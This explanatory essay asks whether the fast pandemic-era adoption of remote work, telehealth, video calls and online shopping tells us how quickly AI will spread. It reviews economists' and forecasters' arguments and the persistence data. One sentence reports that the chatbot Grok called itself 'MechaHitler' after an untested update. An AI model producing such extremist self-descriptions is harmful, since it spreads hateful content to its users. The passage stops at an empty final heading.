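# The COVID-era shift to remote work as evidence on how fast AI could spread

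## The dispute over how fast AI can spread

In spring 2020, as governments closed workplaces to contain COVID-19, millions of people began to work, see doctors and shop from home. They used existing tools. Skype had offered video calls since the mid-2000s and Zoom had sold meeting software since 2013. Few employers had used either much for everyday work, but within weeks of the closures such tools were routine.

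Many economists and computer scientists expect AI to take decades to change the economy, however capable it becomes, because electricity and computers took decades. The long neglect of remote work before 2020 fits that expectation, but its widespread adoption within a few weeks seems to contradict it.

The two sides often mean different things by "spread", which can refer to adoption, diffusion or intensity of use. Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to start using a technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society, including the changes in organisations, rules and habits that go with it. Intensity of use is how much adopters use the technology, for example as a share of their working hours. If a firm installs video-call software on every laptop and each employee then joins one hour-long call a month, every employee has adopted the software. But they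 use it for only about 0.6% of their working hours (one hour out of roughly 160 a month), and diffusion has hardly begun because the firm has kept its offices, schedules and habits.

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Tawil identifies barriers to adoption as one of the core disputes between an "alarmed" camp and a "patient" camp. The alarmed camp expects firms to take up AI almost seamlessly, while the patient camp expects errors and the work of managing change to hold them back.

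### The case for slow diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the patient view its best-known form in April 2025, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is hardly a modest comparison. Their claim is about timing. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains in a summary that both authors reviewed in draft, they divide progress into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Each stage depends on the one before it, but the early stages also need lessons from the later ones, so developers cannot race ahead of the people using their products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, gave each stage an example and its own speed limits:

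| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention: new methods and capabilities | Large language models, which learn from text and generate it | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Innovation: products that use them | An AI code editor | Capable systems are often unreliable, and the last mile of product work is hard |
| Adoption: people and firms start using the products | Individuals create simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety |
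| Diffusion: society adapts | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The safety limit rests on evidence from medicine and criminal justice. In a passage that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes at length and attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend. Most still run on simple statistical models that are decades old. Testers struggle to anticipate every situation a more complex model will meet. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A failure like that gives hospitals a sound reason to hold back, and regulators often require such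 caution anyway.

The need to reorganise work is a separate reason that technologies spread slowly, and the standard precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor kept the old floor plan and at first gained little efficiency, as Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* notes. The larger gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* puts the delay between the invention of electric motors and the transformation of factory production at about fifty years. The same essay notes that railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because people still needed them to haul goods between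 the station and the farm.

Personal computers followed a similar course, somewhat faster. In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, published an analysis of how they affected productivity across industries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that she found a "J-curve" in which computing slightly reduced productivity growth for four years, produced statistically significant gains only after eight, and added the most, about 0.6 percentage points, in year 12. The productivity boom appeared in economy-wide data 15 years after the PC went on sale in 1981. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the PC's launch, the gains from AI would arrive around 2030 and peak around 2034.

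Peng attributes the delay to three causes. Computer components stayed expensive through the 1980s, and many applications, above all the internet, were worth little until enough people used them. Neither obstacle does much to stop someone who already owns a phone from opening a chatbot. The third cause, reorganisation, does apply to AI. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and new ways of working, and firms did not increase their spending on reorganisation until the mid-1990s. The industries that invested most in redesigning work gained the most. Early adoption did not predict success, which is good evidence for distinguishing adoption from diffusion.

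Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar forecast from the structure of the economy. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) begins with the "cost disease", the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy. In the United States, many of these sectors are public or publicly subsidised, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. His evidence is partly anecdotal. For example, he suggests that AI enthusiasts sit in on a university's Faculty Senate meeting.

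Cowen also points to bottlenecks. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of new medicines still depends on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 7.3, and even instant discovery would leave seven. Computer scientists call this principle Amdahl's law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects much faster change than Cowen does, also invokes it, as Fortune (2026) reported in May.

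Cowen also borrows the "O-ring" model from economics, in which the weakest performer in a team sets the output of the whole. Once AI is good enough, the weakest performer is the human, and much of any further gain in machine intelligence is wasted. When Cowen made the bottleneck argument in an interview, Patel asked what he would have said to a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks to dismiss the growth that would follow the Industrial Revolution. The challenge is fair, because bottlenecks can explain a delay, but people also find ways around them, and we can't tell from the argument alone when that will happen.

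Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, though he calls this "very much a guess". An economy growing at 2.5% instead of 2% would be about 16% larger after thirty years. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years, and he doesn't dispute optimists' views of what the models can do. In a talk that Fortune (2026) covered in May, he predicted that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and that the hard part would be the psychological, social and institutional adjustment.

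### The replies

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, which the writer and doctor Scott Alexander helped to write, accuses them of studying the most conservative users when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a budget, IT staff and training, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can just type in a treatment plan. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without much involvement from their institutions. It also points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owner briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

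Narayanan and Kapoor later answered some of these arguments in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, counting those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is a reason to be wary of any headline about how many doctors "use AI", and neither figure measures how much of a doctor's work has changed.

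The same problem affects the most familiar statistic in the debate, ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* counts it among the signs that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor add that two months is too short for people to change how they work. That seems right, but light use at first does not show that use will stay light.

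The AI Futures Project considers the average user the wrong person to watch, because its forecast depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and the military. The laboratories face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. If AI speeds up their research, it could quickly lead to systems that help clear other obstacles, including bureaucratic ones. The Project concedes that factories and robots present more barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. They also acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Historical data on diffusion cannot resolve this part of the dispute, because it concerns a future capability.

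The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn real-world tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand road trials. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because they needed far more data than a person does, and that future systems may not need as much.

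Another reply is that existing firms are slow to adopt AI, but that this may not matter. In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off, and that integration costs and regulation would keep AI on that path. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, agrees but raises the possibility that new firms that use AI well will take customers from firms that do not. Those new firms could then hold a large share of the market even if few workers overall relied heavily on AI.

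In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls diffusion lag "cope", an excuse for what models still cannot do. He notes that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee needs training and may turn out badly. An AI with human abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read a firm's entire files in minutes and the firm could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel argues that employers would pay trillions of dollars a year for such systems. He thinks they spend far less because current models cannot learn on the job as people do.

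Patel may be right about the models of late 2025, but low use is weak evidence for his conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Goldman economist Ronnie Walker still found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI adoption and productivity. Weak models would produce that result, but so would Peng's J-curve, in which computers brought no measurable gain in their first several years. Remote work also weakens Patel's argument, because before 2020 most employers ignored tools that proved good enough for daily use as soon as employers needed them.

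Amodei takes a position between the camps. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he says that models' capabilities are growing on a fast exponential and that their spread through the economy is following on a second one. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but still to take time. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a developer can set up very easily. Individual developers and start-ups adopt such products many months before a large company does, because the company has to satisfy its lawyers, pass security checks, justify the cost and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. He told the podcast Cheeky Pint that there was a "huge overhang" between what models could do and how firms were using them, which is nearly the opposite of Patel's diagnosis.

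Amodei has a commercial interest in fast adoption, and his main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which by his account grew about tenfold a year to reach $9–10 billion in 2025. He is more cautious in his spending plans. He thinks the trillions in revenue could come one to five years after the technology is ready, though he doubts it will take five, and he limits Anthropic's orders for computing power because a forecast wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time", since start-ups will either help established firms adopt AI or displace them.

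### What the pandemic case can test

The pandemic could refute the claim that committees, habits and cautious managers make it impossible for organisations to change quickly, since offices and clinics changed how they worked within weeks. This is especially awkward for Cowen. When an interviewer from Sana Labs asked what would make him raise his growth estimate, he began by describing highly inefficient institutions "leaping on the AI bandwagon" and working as hard as they could to integrate it. In 2020 many such institutions, including universities and their Faculty Senates, quickly adopted video calls. Their usual slowness must therefore depend partly on circumstances, and a forecast that treats it as fixed is wrong.

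The shift to remote work could not disprove the claim that some changes need long trial and learning, because by 2020 developers had spent years making video calls reliable and users already knew roughly how the software could fail. A hospital that starts using a new model in diagnosis does not yet know how the model will fail, and can find out only by observing it in use. Urgency shortens such trials only so far. By Amodei's count, COVID-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach people, even with every government's attention. The fast start with video calls also does not show how long a firm needs to redesign its work around them. Such redesign was the slow part of both electrification and computing.

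## How far remote work, telehealth and online shopping rose, and how much lasted

Remote work, video meetings, telehealth (medical care given by video or telephone) and online shopping all jumped in the spring of 2020, but some of these increases lasted better than others. Remote work in the United States settled at nearly four times its 2019 level. Most medical visits went back to the clinic, and online shopping returned to roughly its pre-pandemic trend. Persistence is the part of a sudden rise in use that remains after its cause has gone. Measuring it requires figures from before the rise, from the peak and from recent months that all count the same thing, and the data for these four activities don't quite meet that standard.

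### Remote work

The most useful US measure is the remote work share, the percentage of paid full workdays that people work from home. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, put it at 7% in 2019, 61.5% at its peak in May 2020, and 28% in June 2023. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, give the newest figure, about 26% for July 2026. They equate the lasting increase with almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace.

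The figures from 2020 onwards come from a monthly online survey that these economists run. It asks people which days of the previous week they worked at least six hours, and where. Someone who worked at home on three of five workdays counts as three home days and two office days. Answering email at home in the evening after a day in the office isn't counted as working from home.

The peak is the least reliable of these numbers. The survey began only in May 2020, so it missed the first weeks of the closures. At first it asked people only where they were currently working, so the early figures are based on a count of workers instead of days. It also left out people who were not working, many of whom had held jobs that can't be done from home. If 50 of 100 workers are at home and 20 of the 50 on site lose their jobs, the share working from home rises from 50% to 62.5%, even though nobody else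 has started working from home. The 2019 figure comes from a separate government survey in which people keep a diary of a single day.

Small monthly changes in the work-from-home share mean little. In the monthly series in *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026), the share was 27.3% in December 2025, 24.5% in January 2026 and 26.9% in March. The annual averages are steadier and still falling slightly. Among people with a four-year college degree, the share fell from 54.5% in 2020 to 34.8% in 2023 and 30.8% in the first part of 2026. Barrero and colleagues describe the pattern since 2023 as stabilising, which is fair compared with the earlier drop, though the share was lower in 2026 than in 2023 for every education group. Employers do not seem to be planning large cuts to remote work. Their plans for the year ahead have stayed around 1.3 to 1.5 days a week at home, close to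 what people already do.

Other surveys report very different numbers because they define remote work differently. In the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26% split the week and 12% worked entirely from home. The remote share is therefore 38% if it includes everyone with at least one day at home, but 12% if it includes only fully remote employees. Including the self-employed raises the share, since in early 2023 nearly half of them were fully remote.

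Surveys of remote work agree more closely when they use the same unit. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey asked people whether they had worked from home on one or two days in the past week, three or four, or at least five. Barrero and colleagues converted the answers into a share of workdays and again got 28% for June 2023. Their own survey, however, excludes people who never use a computer or smartphone, and they warn that it may include too many people who are comfortable with technology.

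### Video meetings

In a public letter to its users in spring 2020, Zoom wrote that it had hosted at most about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020. By April the figure had passed 300 million.

A "participant" is one person joining one meeting, so someone who joins five meetings in a day counts five times. On 22 April Zoom announced 300 million daily "users", then quietly changed the wording to "participants". Its shares were down nearly 7% on the day the press reported the change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom retracts claim of 300M daily active users* (2020). Zoom called the mistake "a genuine oversight", but The Next Web (2020) did not find this convincing.

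Double counting can distort the growth rate as well as the total. If the average user went from two meetings a day to four, a thirtyfold rise in participants would mean only fifteen times as many people. Zoom's accounts also differ on whether the April figure was an average or a peak. Zoom's *Shareholder Letter* for the year compares a December peak of 10 million with an April average of 300 million, while executives quoted in Engadget's *Zoom usage peaked at 300 million daily participants in April* called 300 million the peak. If it was an average, the April peak was higher, and participants grew more than thirtyfold.

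Not all of this use was for work. More than 90,000 schools had accepted Zoom's offer of free help by the time of the spring letter, and the participants included people at weddings and yoga classes. The count also covers only Zoom, so people who switched from a competitor appear as growth, and it doesn't include people who used Microsoft Teams or Webex.

Zoom's revenue in the years since is decent, though rough, evidence that adoption lasted. In the quarter to January 2021, Zoom took in $882.5 million, up 369% from a year earlier, which implies about $188 million in the last quarter before the pandemic. In the quarter it reported in August 2026, Zoom (2026) took in $1,277.2 million, 4.9% more than a year earlier. But revenue is a poor measure of how much customers use video calls, because Zoom also sells other products, such as office phone systems, and a firm pays the same subscription whether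 its staff spend two hours a week on calls or ten.

### Telehealth

The US health department counted about 840,000 telehealth visits in traditional Medicare in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, according to *New HHS Study Shows 63-Fold Increase in Medicare Telehealth Utilization* (2021), a press release from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Traditional Medicare is the part of the public insurance programme for older and disabled people in which the government pays doctors directly. Samson, Couture and colleagues (2023), in *Updated Medicare FFS Telehealth Trends by Beneficiary Characteristics, Visit Specialty, and State*, revised the figures to 860,807 and 53.1 million, and found 37.0 million visits in 2021.

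Even in 2020 those visits made up only 5.3% of the total. The department also found that telehealth's share of Medicare primary care visits rose from 0.1% in February 2020 to 43.5% in April, the peak month, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *HHS Report Released on Telehealth Utilization amid COVID-19*. The 5.3% figure is lower partly because it is an average over a whole year and every kind of care, and partly because Samson and colleagues count each service on a clinician's bill as a visit. One appointment with a blood test and a scan can therefore count as several visits, even though a blood test can't be done by video. As a result, their measure understates how many consultations moved online.

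Telehealth visits rose by 52 million in 2020, which made up for less than a third of the drop of about 179 million in in-person visits. Some of those telehealth visits relied on an old technology, the telephone. Billing records often don't show whether a visit was by video or phone, but up to 18 million of the 2020 visits may have been by phone.

Telehealth use then fell for several years. CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) shows that the share of patients who used telehealth at least once in the year fell from 48% in 2020 to 34% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 25% in both 2023 and 2024, and 23% in 2025. These are shares of people who received any service that Medicare would cover by telehealth. The measure is generous, because a single phone call makes someone a user for the whole year. KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) reports that the quarterly share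 fell from 46.7% in the second quarter of 2020 to 12.5% in the same quarter of 2025.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, says telehealth use is now nearly twice its pre-pandemic level. KFF's baseline appears to be the first quarter of 2020, when 6.9% of patients used telehealth, but that quarter includes the last two weeks of March, after Medicare had relaxed its rules. Telehealth made up less than 0.1% of visits in 2019, so the lasting increase since that year is far larger than a doubling.

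Counting visits gives the lowest estimate of how much telehealth use lasted. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) puts telehealth at more than 40% of Medicare outpatient visits in the first months of the pandemic and about 5% since use stabilised. In the first half of 2025, 4.3 million patients had 11.1 million telehealth visits, an average of about 2.6 each. This use still depends on temporary rules. When the rules lapsed in October 2025, telehealth's share of visits among patients in traditional Medicare fell by 24% within weeks.

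FAIR Health's *Quarterly Telehealth Regional Tracker, January–March 2026* (2026) has the newest data, but they come from the claims of a different population, commercially insured patients. Telehealth's share of the services billed rose from 5.0% in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.5% in the first quarter of 2026, according to AAPP's *Mental Health Continues To Drive Most Telehealth Claims*. The share of patients with a telehealth claim rose from 17.3% to 18.4%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US telehealth utilization climbs 10.1% in Q1, led by mental health visits*. Telehealth does not appear to be fading among these patients, though one quarter's rise does not establish a trend.

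Telehealth use varied widely between kinds of care. Samson and colleagues found that telehealth accounted for 57% of Medicare visits to mental health specialists at the April 2020 peak and still 35% at the end of 2021. For other specialists, the share fell from 10% to 1%. Endocrinologists, who treat diabetes and other hormonal conditions, held about half their visits remotely in spring 2020 and about a tenth by the end of 2021. Talking therapy works almost as well by video as in person, but much other medicine requires an examination or a test.

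### Online shopping

Online purchases rose from about 11% of US retail sales at the end of 2019 to about 16% in the second quarter of 2020, according to quarterly Census Bureau data. The share then fell to between 14% and 15% over the next two years, but by 2025 it was again about 16%.

Like the peak in remote work, the 2020 jump in online shopping's share of retail sales overstates the change. Online sales rose by nearly a third in one quarter, but total retail sales fell at the same time because shops were shut, which pushed the share up further. The measure also leaves out restaurant meals and most travel bookings, while its denominator includes cars and petrol, which few people buy online.

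In *E-commerce During Covid*, Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues (2022) estimated the online share of consumer spending in 47 economies, using Mastercard transactions scaled up to represent all spending. The share rose from about 10% in 2019 to about 15% at the height of the pandemic, then fell to about 12% in 2021, so most of the increase had gone within two years. The increase lasted longer in retail and restaurants than elsewhere.

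Shopify, a Canadian company that sells software to online shops, expected the pandemic to permanently advance the growth of online shopping by five or even ten years, and it hired staff to match. In July 2022 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that the company would lay off about a tenth of its workforce. He admitted that the bet had been wrong and that the online share of shopping was back to roughly where pre-COVID data suggested it would be. Shopify had also been among the first prominent companies to commit to high levels of remote work, as Barrero and colleagues note, and that decision anticipated the direction of the economy much more accurately.

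### How persistence compares

One simple measure of persistence is the remaining increase divided by the peak increase. For remote work, this is (26 − 7) ÷ (61.5 − 7), or about 35%.

| Series | Before | Peak | Recent level | Part of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work share, US | 7% (2019) | 61.5% (May 2020) | About 26% (July 2026) | About 35% |
| Zoom's daily meeting participants | 10 million (December 2019) | Over 300 million (April 2020) | No comparable figure | Unknown, though revenue kept growing |
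| Telehealth, share of Medicare outpatient visits | Under 1% (2019) | Over 40% (spring 2020) | About 5% (2025) | About 12% |
| E-commerce share, US | About 11% (late 2019) | About 16% (second quarter of 2020) | About 16% (2025) | Little, after allowing for the earlier trend |

The same formula would give persistence of about 100% for online shopping, which is misleading because the e-commerce share was already growing by a little under one percentage point a year before 2020. At that pace, it would have reached about 16% by 2025 without the pandemic. Most of the extra online shopping in 2020 would have moved online within a few years anyway.

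Remote work was not growing as fast before the pandemic. If the lasting increase equals almost 40 years of earlier growth, the share was rising by about half a percentage point a year and would have reached 10% or 11% by 2026. Allowing for that growth lowers remote work's persistence only to about 30%. Of the four, it is the clearest case of a sudden shock causing a lasting increase.

A change looks more lasting when we count people instead of visits or days. Telehealth's share of visits fell to about 12% of its peak, but the share of patients using it fell only to about 27% of its peak on KFF's quarterly figures. Many patients evidently kept using telehealth, but less often.

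### Who was left out

Most American workers were never part of the lasting shift to remote work. Even in 2020, people in restaurants, construction, factories and many healthcare jobs typically worked on site or did not work. Barrero and colleagues cite an estimate by Dingel and Neiman that before the pandemic 37% of US workers held jobs they could do entirely from home. Many other jobs include some tasks that people can do at home, so Barrero and colleagues think employers and workers have a real choice about remote work in at least half of all jobs.

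Remote work varies by industry and education. In 2023, employees in the information sector, which includes software and media, worked 2.6 days a week at home, compared with 0.7 in transport and warehousing. Hospitality and food service workers reported 0.65 days, which seems high for cooks and waiters and may partly reflect an online sample that over-represents people comfortable with technology. In 2026, people with graduate degrees worked 33% of their days at home, compared with 19% for people with no more than a high school education.

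Some workers missed out on remote work because of their employer's policy. Researchers found that 45% of Honda's 2022 job advertisements for engineers offered some remote work, compared with 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and none at Tesla. In 2019 the share had been close to zero at all four.

Telehealth left out different groups. In 2024, 26% of urban Medicare patients used it, compared with 19% of rural ones, a gap KFF attributes partly to poorer broadband. Poorer patients used telehealth more, with 35% of those who also qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, using it, compared with 23% of other Medicare patients. Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues found that the online share of shopping rose most in economies where it had already been high, widening the gap between countries.

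## Why the change took weeks, and what took longer

Remote work had been growing slowly since long before 2020. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2021), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences*, calculate from government time diaries that Americans with a bachelor's degree worked at home for the full day on 4.0% of days in 2003 and 8.5% in 2019. At that pace, the share would have doubled again by about 2035. More than a third of workers already had jobs they could do entirely from home, so the nature of the work was not the main obstacle.

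### Five causes of the jump

The office suddenly lost most of its value. Employers generally rated remote work as less productive than office work, but in May 2020 stay-at-home orders covered almost 90% of US counties, and social distancing hampered the offices that stayed open. *The work-from-home technology boon* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2021) explains that this made remote work the more productive option, even without any improvement in remote work itself. The length of the closures also mattered, since employers planned more remote work for after the pandemic where lockdowns had been stricter and longer (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, *Working from Home Around the World*, 2022). A closure of two or three weeks would probably have changed much less.

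The tools for working from home were already in place. Affordable PCs with word processors and spreadsheets arrived in the early 1990s, work email a few years later, fast home internet in the early 2000s, smartphones by 2010 and usable video calls in the decade after that. To see how much these tools mattered, Davis, Ghent and Gregory simulated the same pandemic in 1990. They assumed that the productivity of home work relative to office work was then a third of its 2019 level, and that the pandemic halved office productivity. In the simulation, people went to the office as much as before and became poorer. The result depends on the assumed productivity of home work, though an insurance company, for example, would probably have struggled to operate from its employees' homes without email.

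Switching to remote work took little time or money and caused little disruption because the tools already existed. Barrero, Bloom and Davis surveyed 22,500 Americans during 2020 for *Why Working From Home Will Stick* (2021). Those who had worked from home had spent an average of 14 hours, less than two working days, learning how to do it and arranging a space. Together, they and their employers had spent about $600 per worker on equipment, of which employers paid 62%. These figures exclude what firms spent on their own servers and networks.

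Everyone also switched at once. Remote work depends heavily on what economists call a coordination effect, in which one user gains from a technology because others use it too. A law firm that moved its meetings to video in 2018 would have had to persuade each client to join, but in April 2020 the clients were at home as well. Barrero and colleagues add that firms could now learn what remote work was like when their customers and suppliers did it too, which a pilot project with a few employees could not have shown them.

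The forced trial corrected mistaken beliefs about working from home. James Gorman, then chief executive of the bank Morgan Stanley, said that three months earlier he would have called sending 90% of staff home "a test I'm not prepared to take", because the consequences of being wrong were so serious. Barrero and colleagues compare such a firm to a gambler who knows what one slot machine pays and has to pay to try another. The pandemic forced every firm to try remote work. Afterwards, 61.5% of people who had worked from home said it had gone better than they expected, and only 13.2% said worse. If expectations had been right on average, good and bad surprises would have roughly balanced. A strike on the London Underground had a similar effect on a smaller scale, when commuters had to find other routes and kept using some of them afterwards.

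An earlier study of American call-centre workers helps explain why managers had been so pessimistic. Emanuel and Harrington found that the same worker got 8% more done at home, but that the people who chose to work from home before the pandemic were 12% less productive to begin with. A manager who compared home workers with office workers would have blamed working from home for a gap that came from which workers had chosen it.

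Most of the workers surveyed like remote work, so their ratings of it are probably too high. Employers were less positive at first, reporting an average productivity loss of 20% from remote work in a 2020 survey by Bartik, Cullen and others. By 2021 the median business owner reported a gain, according to *The Rise of Remote Work* (Bartik, Cullen and colleagues, 2024). An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but the change from a loss to a gain suggests that firms got better at remote work by doing it.

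Medicine also needed a change in the rules. Before 2020, Medicare generally paid for telehealth only if the patient was in a rural area and went to an approved site. The 2020 waivers let patients anywhere in the country have appointments from home. They also let more kinds of practitioners provide them, including physical therapists, speech-language pathologists and audiologists, as Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years* sets out.

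Officials lifted the restrictions within weeks, but six years later most of these waivers are still temporary. Congress has extended them repeatedly, often for short periods, and let them lapse again at the end of January 2026 during a four-day government shutdown. A law signed on 3 February restored them retroactively and keeps them in force until 31 December 2027, according to McGuireWoods' *Understanding Congress' Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*. Congress has permanently allowed home appointments for mental health care. A proposed law, the CONNECT for Health Act, would do the same for the rest, according to AADSM's *Congress Extends Telehealth Flexibilities Through 2027*.

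### Two models of why remote work lasted

These causes explain the jump better than they explain why so many people stayed at home once offices were safe. In Davis, Ghent and Gregory's model, they stayed because remote work had become more productive. Its productivity depends on the available technology and on the largest amount of remote work the economy has ever done:

remote productivity = technology × (most remote work ever done)^δ

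The exponent δ measures the strength of the coordination effect. Because the formula uses the historical maximum, the gain remains when some people return to the office. For high-skilled workers, estimated remote productivity relative to the office rose 82%, from 0.365 before the pandemic to 0.665 after it. (The 2022 draft gives the rise as 88%, which does not match its own ratio.) For low-skilled workers, the rise was 48%. In the simulation, remote work grew almost sixfold during the pandemic, from 0.059 to 0.341, which gives a δ of 0.338 for high-skilled workers. At that value, a 10% increase in remote work makes high-skilled remote work about 3% more productive.

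The economists inferred these productivity gains from surveys in which remote work was expected to quadruple, a forecast that proved close to right. They calculated how much more productive remote work would have to be for people to choose that much of it. This method counts any increase in remote work that came from better information as a productivity gain.

The paper runs two tests of the rival view that remote work was this good all along and employers did not know. First, if that were true, the paper's model could match the low use of remote work in 2019 only by assuming that low-skilled workers disliked employers who allowed it. Yet in an experiment, applicants for call-centre jobs were willing to give up 8% of their pay to work from home. Second, if remote work stayed at its pandemic level, offices should have lost about half their value, but the share prices of office landlords implied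 a fall of less than 5% by the end of 2021. This second test is weaker evidence, because employers could have been badly misinformed and still have wanted most people back for part of the week, and because many tenants had years left on their leases.

Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg (2025), in *Remote Work and City Structure*, offer an explanation for why remote work lasted that doesn't require a jump in productivity. In their model, some cities have two stable outcomes. In the first, many people commute downtown, and the trip is worth making because they learn from and do business with one another. In the second, few people commute, so a day at the office offers less and staying at home makes sense. Switching costs, such as fitting out a home office or buying a car, discourage people from going back and forth between the two ways of working. A lockdown can therefore push a city from the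 first outcome into the second, where it stays after the lockdown ends. A city where contact with other workers matters less has only one stable outcome and returns to it.

Phone location data fit this well. Downtown trips collapsed everywhere in spring 2020. By mid-2022 they had recovered fully in the smallest US cities but settled at about 60% of their earlier level in the largest. In New York and San Francisco the figure was about 40%. The type of work explains only part of the gap. In the cities that recovered fully, 34% of workers had jobs suited to remote work, compared with 43% in cities where trips stayed down by at least 40%. A large nationwide rise in remote productivity should have kept trips at least slightly below their earlier level in both groups.

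Monte and colleagues also find that remote workers' pay hardly changed relative to that of similar office workers between 2018 and 2022. That counts against an 80% jump in productivity, though not decisively, because employers can keep part of any gain when staff accept lower pay to work at home. The two models are compatible, and both effects were probably at work, but they differ on whether the lasting change is an improvement. A new habit can last even if it leaves people worse off, because nobody wants to be the first to go back. Monte and colleagues estimate that people in the cities that switched are on average 2.3% worse off, because they lost more from having fewer people working in city centres than they saved on commuting.

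### A worked example

Suppose a firm produces output worth 100 a month when its staff work in the office and 85 when they work at home, and that a switch in either direction costs 30. These numbers are invented.

| Situation | Office output | Remote output | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 100 | 85 | Stays in the office |
| Lockdown | 5 | 85 | Goes remote and recovers the cost of 30 in about 11 days |
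| Afterwards, having learned nothing | 100 | 85 | Returns and recovers the cost in two months |
| Afterwards, having learned and invested | 100 | 98 | Probably stays remote, since returning would take 15 months to pay off |
| The same, but its clients also stay remote | 90 | 98 | Stays remote |

Before the pandemic, a firm that would have produced 102 at home but expected 85 would also have stayed in the office and never discovered its mistake. During the lockdown, even a badly run remote firm produced more than an empty office, so the speed of the switch is weak evidence of how good remote work was. What happened next depended on how much of the gap between 85 and 100 each activity could close, and on how hard it was to return to the office.

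Much work later returned to the office, but not all of it. Staff had learned the software, firms had bought equipment, and some firms had given up office space they would have had to rent again. Few workers had to choose one place for the whole week, and splitting it made sense because concentrated work often goes better at home and joint work in the office. In the plans workers reported in 2020, almost three quarters of the expected fall in remote work came from people switching from full-time remote work to working at home part of the week.

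In medicine, the gap between remote and in-person care closed mainly in mental health, because doctors can't examine an abdomen by video, even with practice and better equipment. Clinics may also have been reluctant to invest in remote care because the rules were temporary and Medicare might stop paying for it. Shoppers could switch between stores and online shopping with almost no effort or expense, and many returned to stores once they were worth visiting again.

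### What took longer

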